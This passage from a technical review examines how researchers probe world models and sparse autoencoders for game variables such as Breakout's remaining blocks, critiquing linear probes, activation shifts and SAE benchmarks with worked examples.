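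In IRIS, a probe on the autoencoder's output reached an R² of 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the best transformer layer scored only 0.02 higher. DIAMOND's results varied much more between layers. R² for the ball was negative in the early layers, the bottleneck had the best linear result at 0.81, and later layers scored lower. In one later layer, the nonlinear probe reached 0.91 while the linear probe scored −0.27.

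Zhang concludes that both models represent the game approximately linearly. In DIAMOND, this holds at the bottleneck, where the nonlinear probe gained only 0.04, but not at every layer. Zhang also does not state whether frames from the same game were kept together when the data was divided. If neighbouring frames were split between the training and test sets, the test set contained near-copies of training frames, which would raise the scores.

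### Comparing the best latent with the whole code

None of these probes can detect whether a variable lies along a single latent dimension, because a linear probe of the whole code can undo any rotation of that code. The penalty in ridge regression does not change this, since rotating the weights preserves their length. The nonlinear probes have the same limitation, because their first layer also takes weighted sums of the latent dimensions.

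A direct test is to compare two values of R² for the same factor and the same frames:

1. Fit a probe to the whole code and measure its R² on games left out of the training.
2. Fit a separate probe to each latent alone and choose the best latent on the training games.
3. Measure the R² of that one latent on the games left out.

Probes for single latents should be able to fit curves, because a latent that always rises with the number of blocks, but at an uneven rate, would still be useful to a person reading it. The latent should be chosen on the training games because the best of many latents will look good partly by chance on the games used to choose it.

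The next table shows what to expect when a code determines the number of blocks exactly and linearly. It assumes uncorrelated, normally distributed latents with equal variance.

| Where the code stores the number of blocks | R², whole code | R², best latent |
|---|---|---|
| On one latent | 1 | 1 |
| On two latents, rotated by 30 degrees | 1 | 0.75 |
| On two latents, rotated by 45 degrees | 1 | 0.5 |
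| Evenly over 30 latents | 1 | 0.03 |

Randomly rotated copies of the code provide a baseline. Rotation leaves the result for the whole code unchanged, so any drop in the best latent's R² is due to the choice of axes. For 30 latents like those in the table, a random rotation gives a best R² of roughly 0.2. A best R² of 0.25 in a trained model would therefore be little evidence that its axes are special with respect to the blocks, whereas 0.9 would clearly show that they are.

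If a nonlinear probe of the whole code predicts a factor well but a linear one does not, the factor does not lie along a straight direction. This could happen with the hyperbolic codes of Nagano and colleagues, whose length followed the reward. If no probe predicts the factor well, it may be missing from the code or just hard to extract, and the decoder's pictures can help distinguish these cases.

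The latent that best predicts the number of blocks left may also track other variables, even if its R² is high. If it tracks only the blocks, it should predict the positions of the paddle and the ball poorly, and its relation to the blocks should hold among frames with the same score or elapsed time. Refitting the whole-code probe without that latent tests whether the rest of the code also contains the number of blocks. If the R² hardly falls, it does, and changing that latent alone may not change the wall that the decoder draws.

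None of the three probing studies reports this comparison. It would need no new training if the model's codes and labels were already stored.

### Shifting hidden states along a probe's direction

A network can contain information that it never uses, so Zhang also changed the hidden states of IRIS and observed its predictions. The study took the linear probe's weights for a factor, scaled them to a vector ŵ of length 1, and replaced the hidden state h in the transformer's layer 5 by

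h′ = h + αŵ

It then measured the KL divergence between the predicted tokens with and without the shift. For the ball's two coordinates and the paddle's position, the size of the shift correlated with the KL divergence at 0.97. Zhang takes this to confirm that the model uses these directions.

The correlation does not support this conclusion, because almost any direction would produce it. The KL divergence is zero when α = 0 and can never be negative, so it has a minimum there. A smooth curve is flat at its minimum, so for small shifts the divergence grows with the square of the shift:

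KL ≈ cα²

where c depends on the direction. If α takes evenly spaced values from zero upwards, the correlation between α and α² is √15/4, or 0.968. The approximation seems reasonable here, since even at α = 40 the divergence was only 0.002 for the ball and 0.033 for the paddle.

A control would shift the hidden state in random directions and compare the effects with that of a shift in the ball's direction. If the hidden state has 256 numbers and only the ball's direction affects the predictions, a random shift of the same length would have about 1/256 of the effect on average, because the squared cosine between a random direction and the ball's direction averages 1/256. If random shifts instead produced a divergence of around 0.002, the ball's direction would be no more important than any other. A stricter control would use differences between the hidden states of randomly chosen frames,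 because the hidden states may never vary along a completely random direction.

The same α may represent different distances on the screen for the paddle and the ball, because the shift changes each probe's reading by α times the length of that probe's original weights, which can differ. Zhang infers that the model may rely more on the paddle because its effect is about 16 times as large as the ball's. Since the divergence grows with the square of the shift, a paddle shift four times as large as the ball's would be enough to produce that difference. Shifts that move each object by the same number of pixels would give a fairer comparison.

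The KL divergence also measures only how much the prediction changed, not what changed. After a shift along the ball's direction, IRIS might predict a ball further to the right, two balls, or a damaged wall. Its decoder can turn the predicted tokens into a picture, so a researcher could check whether the ball had moved the intended distance and everything else had stayed in place.

Shifting a hidden state along a probe's weights is likely to change other factors too, because the weights may not point in the direction the state moves when the probed factor changes. Suppose a layer stores z₁ = b + p and z₂ = p, where b is the number of blocks and p is the paddle's position, both rescaled. The probe for b computes z₁ − z₂, so its direction is (1, −1), but only z₁ changes when a block disappears. Shifting the state by (½, −½) raises b by 1 as intended, but also lowers p by ½, which moves the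 paddle.

Zhang also tried a coarser intervention, replacing one of the 16 tokens at a time with zeros, an average or a random token. The tokens ranked similarly by effect under all three replacements. Replacing a token in the region Zhang labels "score/brick" had the largest effect, with a divergence above 1 and about half of the predicted tokens changed. This is many times the effect of shifting the ball or the paddle, but replacing the token may damage both the displayed score and the wall, so the result cannot be attributed to either.

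The study also measured attention, the weights a transformer gives to different tokens. The four most selective of IRIS's 40 attention heads concentrated on different parts of the screen. This suggests that some heads specialize by location, but a region can contain several factors, so the result does not show that any one head represents the blocks.

### Interventions on an autoencoder and on the game

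For an autoencoder, the corresponding intervention is a latent traversal, which varies one latent dimension, holds the others fixed, and decodes the results into images. The test would be stricter if a program measured these images instead of a person judging them by eye. The program could check each block's patch of the screen, count the blocks drawn, and record the positions of the paddle and the ball. It should also record each block's brightness, in case the whole wall fades evenly, as in the idealised linear model.

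Testing the encoder requires an intervention on the game. With an emulator that can write to the console's memory, a researcher could clear the bit for one block, have the console redraw the frame, and compare the encoder's codes for the frames before and after. Repeating this for many blocks and frames would show whether the same latent changes by a similar amount whichever block disappears. A latent that responds strongly to blocks on the left and weakly to blocks on the right encodes part of the wall's pattern rather than the number remaining.

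Such edits can also produce frames that never occur in play. Since the score and the wall occupy different bytes, a researcher could remove a block without adding points, or change the displayed score while the wall stays full. This would separate the two factors more directly than any selection of recorded frames. But the encoder's codes for these frames may be unreliable because its training data contained nothing like them, so small edits to ordinary frames are safer.

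### Accurate decoding with inaccurate prediction

A world model can get a perfect probe score and still be a poor model of the game. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, studied three world models (DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM) on three simple simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. They fitted nonlinear probes to the frozen codes and kept whole episodes together when splitting the data. They reported each error as a percentage of the error of a control with shuffled targets, so 0% is perfect and 100% is no better than the control.

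Position errors were between 0% and 7% in most conditions, and velocity errors between 3% and 22%. Velocity errors were much larger for models that received images than for models that received the true state. When TD-MPC2 and LeWM received one frame at a time instead of three, the velocity error rose to about 130%, as expected, since a single frame does not show velocity. Likewise, a single frame of Breakout would show the number of blocks left but not the ball's direction or speed.

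They also tested whether each model could predict its own future codes. Given only one code and the actions that followed, the model predicted a series of later codes, which the researchers compared with the codes of the actual frames. They call the R² of this comparison latent rollout consistency. For TD-MPC2 trained on images of the cart and pole, it was only 0.30 after ten steps, although the model performed the task well and its velocity error was 11%.

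One artificial example uses the true state as the code and adds noise only to the predicted transitions. With more noise, the predictions and task performance got worse, but the probes' R² stayed at 1. A Breakout model could similarly have a latent that gives the exact number of blocks left in every frame, yet fail to lower that number when the predicted ball hits a block.

Latent rollout consistency cannot reveal axis alignment either. It weights each latent's R² by that latent's variance, so it depends only on the total squared error and the total variance, which don't change when the code is rotated.

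## Sparse autoencoders trained on game-playing networks

Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for directions without the labelled variables that a probe needs. An SAE has many latents, but only a few are allowed to be active for any one input. SAEs are usually trained on the hidden states of another network, such as one that has learned to play a game, so the latents describe that network's internal activity.

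### How sparsity chooses axes

A common SAE turns a hidden state h into latents f and back again:

f = ReLU(W_e(h − b_d) + b_e) and ĥ = W_d f + b_d

Training sets the matrices W_e and W_d and the offsets b_e and b_d, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. For an SAE with m latents, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

where λ sets the weight of the sparsity penalty. Each column of W_d is the direction of one latent and has length 1. Without this limit, training could halve every latent and double every column, which would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

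Rotating the code of a plain autoencoder leaves its loss unchanged, but it changes this L1 penalty. For example, if one feature is present and another is absent, the code might be (1, 0), which has a penalty of 1 when λ = 1. Rotating the code by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71) and raises the penalty to about 1.41.

The L1 penalty favors the original axes only when the features are rare. If both are present, the code (1, 1) has a penalty of 2, but its rotated version (0, 1.41) has a penalty of only 1.41. If each feature is present with probability q, independently of the other, the average penalty is 2q for the original axes and 1.41 · q(2 − q) for the rotated ones. The original axes have the lower average only if q is below about 0.59. ReLU is a stricter constraint, because it cannot output the negative value in (−0.71, 0.71), the rotated version of (0, 1).

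TopK SAEs keep only the K largest latents for each input instead of using a penalty. The code (1, 0) uses one of those K latents, while (0.71, 0.71) uses two.

SAEs can have more latents than inputs because they limit only how many latents are active at once. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain that a dataset may contain many concepts while a single example contains few. Chess has 12 kinds of piece and 64 squares, so there are 768 possible facts of the form "this piece stands on this square", but at most 32 are true at once. A network whose hidden state has 512 numbers cannot give each fact its own number. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes the same problem in networks that control robots, where each number in a layer mixes parts of many quantities.

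### Latents for chess and Othello boards

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of SAEs against known answers in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*. They used two small transformers that predict the next move in chess or Othello. The transformers received only lists of moves, but earlier probes had shown that their hidden states represent the board. For each game, the researchers trained more than 500 SAEs, with 4,096 or 8,192 latents for hidden states of 512 numbers. They then used two scores to compare the latents with the positions of the pieces on the board.

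**Coverage** measures how well single latents match single facts. A latent counts as "on" when it exceeds a chosen fraction of its highest value. Each fact gets the F1 score of the latent that detects it best, and coverage is the average of these scores.

**Board reconstruction** can use several latents to detect one fact. For each fact, the researchers used 1,000 games to list the latents for which the fact was true at least 95% of the time when they were on. In another 1,000 games, they predicted that the fact was true whenever any latent on its list was on, and computed the F1 score for the whole board.

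| Score | SAE, trained network | SAE, network with random weights | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, chess | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| Coverage, Othello | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.99 |
| Board reconstruction, chess | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| Board reconstruction, Othello | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.99 |

These are the best scores of any SAE, and an appendix gives lower ones for chess, 0.41 and 0.67. Coverage is closer to a measure of axis alignment, and the SAEs did only moderately well on it. Karvonen and colleagues explain that many latents detect a combination, such as a white pawn on e4 with a white knight on f3. When such a latent is active, there is almost always a white pawn on e4, but it is inactive in most positions that have one. Several of these latents together can recover the board even though no single latent represents one square.

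The study also changed the penalty during training by replacing each latent in the sum with its p-th power and lowering p from 1 to 0.2. At p = 0.2, the code (1, 0) still has a penalty of 1, but (0.71, 0.71) has a penalty of 1.87, so mixing is penalized more heavily. This improved coverage to about the level of Gated SAEs, a more elaborate design that takes 50% more computation to run.

Some of the high scores had little to do with the board. Coverage for whether the player to move still has a queen was 0.96 on the trained network and 0.93 on the one with random weights. Coverage for whether the player is in check was 1.00 on the trained network and 0.13 on the random one. Queens tend to disappear as the game goes on, so a latent that tracks the move number can predict whether one remains, much as a latent for elapsed time can predict how many blocks are left in Breakout.

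The researchers excluded pieces on their starting squares from the board scores for the same reason. Including them raised the reconstruction score of an SAE on the chess network's first layer from 0.01 to 0.52, even though that layer contains very little information about the board. A similar score for Breakout would need to exclude the upper rows early in the game, when nearly every block is still in place.

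### An agent that infers hidden rules

In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that plays the Game of Hidden Rules (GOHR). The agent clears a board of nine objects by putting each one in the correct bucket out of four. One of two hidden rules assigns a bucket to each shape, and no shape has the same bucket under both rules. The agent can find out which rule applies only by making a move, which the game accepts or rejects. It often tries one rule first and switches to the other if the game rejects the move.

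The researchers trained an SAE on the agent's hidden states at the moments when it chose an object or a bucket. They added a loss term that trains the latents to predict the agent's scores for its possible actions. They then compared the latents with eight concepts, one for each of the four shapes and four buckets the agent could choose.

A latent's precision for a concept is the share of the latent's active moments in which the concept is present. The latents selected for each concept are all those with a precision of at least 0.8. Recall is the share of the concept's occurrences in which at least one selected latent is active. Group precision is the share of moments with at least one selected latent active in which the concept is present. The last column shows recall averaged over precision thresholds from 0.30 to 0.98.

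| Concepts | Recall | Group precision | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 0.785 | 0.722 | 0.824 |
| Buckets | 1.000 | 0.513 | 1.000 |
| All eight | 0.892 | 0.617 | 0.912 |

The perfect recall for buckets is less impressive than it looks. When at least one of the latents selected for a bucket was active, the agent chose that bucket only about half the time, although the figure for each latent alone was at least 80%. This can happen when the latents are active in the same correct cases but in different incorrect ones, so combining them adds more incorrect cases than correct ones. The extra term in the loss also rewarded the SAE for retaining the agent's choice of bucket, which the test measured. Tan and colleagues do not report scores for an untrained agent, so it is unclear how much of the result depends on what the agent learned.

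Each latent they describe represents a combination of variables. One is active when the agent puts a square in bucket 2 and the move succeeds. Another is active at the start of a game when the agent puts a circle in bucket 1, a move that succeeds about half the time. These latents are easy to name, but they do not separate the shape from the bucket or from the stage of the game.

### Comparisons with random directions

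A latent that people can name is not necessarily a feature that the SAE discovered. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this first on artificial data. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and summed about 20 of them to make each example. They gave four kinds of SAE the right number of latents and level of sparsity.

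When some directions were much more common than others, all four kinds of SAE reconstructed about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions and TopK recovered 43%. Almost all the directions they found were among the most common. When all the directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but another kind, BatchTopK, found only 3 of the 3,200. This suggests that a Breakout SAE could reconstruct hidden states fairly well and still miss features that appear only when the wall is nearly empty.

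The researchers then trained SAEs on language models while keeping some parts of the SAEs at or near random values. In one control, each latent's direction could move only slightly from its random starting point. The table compares ordinary SAEs with these controls, though not every row uses the same control.

| Test | Ordinary SAE | SAE with random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
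| Interpretability, rated by a language model | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting a concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the controls match ordinary SAEs, but their significance tests show that training helps slightly. Ordinary SAEs did significantly better at reconstructing variance in all 30 comparisons, at predicting concepts in 21, and at editing facts in 20. The tests still give little reason to trust a latent just because it has a plausible name, since with tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance.

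Several latents may represent a concept together, so the researchers predicted each concept from its best five latents. Ordinary SAEs beat the best control by only 3.0–7.9%.

The chess and Othello study used a different control, training the SAE normally on a randomised network. This control shows that the board information came from the network's training, but not that the SAE's learned directions were better than random ones. A Breakout study would need both controls.

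### Whether the benchmarks can detect a better SAE

Small differences between scores may also come from the tests themselves. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs on language models. Two of its scores measure the effect of removing selected latents, one on a spurious association and the other on one of several related concepts. At some settings, both scores fell as training continued, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. Chanin recommends against using either score.

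The most reliable test measures how well concepts can be predicted from a few latents, using 113 datasets instead of the usual five. Even this test did not reliably rank similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of one design with three random seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores differed between the variants by more than chance variation, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

These results also limit what we can conclude from the random controls. Chanin estimates that scores from two single runs on the usual single-latent test must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The gap between 0.72 and 0.69 is slightly smaller. Averaging several runs can detect smaller gaps, but a test this coarse could miss a real improvement. Knowing the game state avoids part of the problem, because researchers can check a latent against the actual board.

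### Different latents from the same data

Sparsity does not fully determine the axes, since retraining an SAE can change the latents themselves and not only their order. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared SAEs that differed only in random seed. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same latent in the other SAE. Only 42% of latents were shared for a small language model, and 30% for a larger one with a larger SAE. Many of the unshared latents were still easy to interpret.

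TopK SAEs varied more between seeds than SAEs with the absolute-value penalty, although TopK recovered the true directions best on the artificial data above. Korznikov and colleagues found that, on real language models, TopK had no such advantage over random controls.

Better training choices may make SAEs more consistent. *Position* (2025) reports an average similarity of 0.80 between the matched latents of TopK SAEs trained separately on a language model. This average is not directly comparable with the 30% and 42% figures, which are shares of latents above a threshold.

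Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on a small language model and measured how often each latent reappeared in the other runs. The average was about 75%. Stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable latents were active in 0.18% of cases on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones.

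The unstable latents pointed in different directions in each run, but together they covered much the same subspace, so they were not just noise. Sparsity had therefore narrowed down where the information lay without determining the individual directions within that subspace. If the number of blocks were encoded in such a subspace, a probe could find it in every run, but the latent that best matched it would change with the random seed.

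The latents an autoencoder learns also depend on how the network scales its hidden states, even though rescaling them doesn't change the information they contain. In *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, Xiao and Wilson (2026) stretched some directions of artificial data up to 100 times as much as others. Undoing the stretching before training raised the average similarity between learned and true directions from 0.506 to 0.913. When they instead generated the sparse features in the stretched space, undoing the stretching lowered the similarity from 0.836 to 0.482.

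Peng and colleagues defend SAEs more broadly, arguing that they are most useful for discovering concepts nobody has specified in advance, while simpler methods often work better for known ones. The number of remaining blocks is a known concept, and the linear probes on chess and Othello also did better than the SAEs. An SAE would still be useful for testing whether a network separates the count from other variables without being trained to.

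### How a count of blocks might fare

Sparsity should discourage an autoencoder from learning a latent proportional to the number of blocks left in Breakout. Such a latent would be active in every frame that still has blocks, whereas sparsity favours features that are usually absent. This is a prediction, because the board-game studies did not test a count.

An SAE can partly avoid this penalty by storing the full wall in the offset b_d and using latents only for missing blocks. Suppose each block has its own direction in the hidden state, at right angles to the others, and a missing block changes the state by 1 along its direction. If a latent's direction captures a change of size c, the latent's best value f minimises (c − f)² + λf. This gives f = c − λ/2, so the latent is worth using only when λ is below 2c.

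| What the latent represents | Change captured, c | Useful if λ is below |
|---|---|---|
| One missing block | 1 | 2 |
| A missing row of 18 blocks | √18 = 4.24 | 8.5 |
| Three missing rows | √54 = 7.35 | 14.7 |
| The total, with any 54 blocks missing | 54/√108 = 5.20 | 10.4 |

With a small λ, the SAE can use a separate latent for each block. If a whole row is missing, however, one latent for the row adds 4.24 to the sparsity penalty, while 18 separate latents add 18. Sparsity therefore also favours latents for blocks that disappear together, much like the combinations of pieces in chess. A latent for the total number of missing blocks gives equal weight to all 108 blocks, so it captures less of the change than a latent for the missing rows. It would do better if the gaps were scattered differently in every game, but at λ = 10 it would still stay at zero until about 52 blocks were gone.

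A game-playing network might instead store the number of blocks left separately from the individual blocks. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied a similar count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that has to track how many characters it has written on a line. A linear probe predicted this count with an R² of 0.985, but a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers, had ten latents that each responded to a range of counts. One was active at about 35–55 characters and another at about 45–65. Other latents responded to the number of characters remaining on the line.

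The network stored the count along a curve, and a sparsity penalty can favour dividing a curve into ranges. Suppose the count moves the hidden state along a quarter of a circle with radius 1. Two latents pointing to the ends of the arc can reproduce every point, with an average penalty of 1.27. A third latent in the middle reduces this to 1.05, with at most two latents active at once. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) likewise finds that SAEs can slightly reduce their loss by covering a curved feature with more latents. If the count lay on a straight line from the offset, one latent would give the lowest possible penalty.

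Autoencoders can also divide a quantity into ranges outside language. In *Discretization of continuous input spaces in the hippocampal autoencoder* (2024), the latents of a sparse autoencoder trained on images covered largely separate regions of image space, while those of a dense autoencoder overlapped much more. However, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) that sparse autoencoders often mix latents for narrow ranges with latents that cover a whole quantity.

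In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar found ranges for quantities that a language model can compute from individual tokens, but not for quantities that require combining information from many positions. Counting blocks requires combining information from across the wall, so the result for characters may not carry over to Breakout.

Comparing the best latent with the whole code would not reveal whether latents each cover a range of block counts. Suppose all counts are equally common and ten on–off latents each cover a tenth of the range. A linear probe on all ten would have an R² of 0.99, but the best single latent would reach only 0.27, and a rotated code can produce a similar gap. Plotting each latent's average value against the number of blocks would distinguish the two, since a latent for a range rises and falls within it. This would be simpler to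 try on the GOHR agent, because its board starts with nine objects and empties one object at a time.
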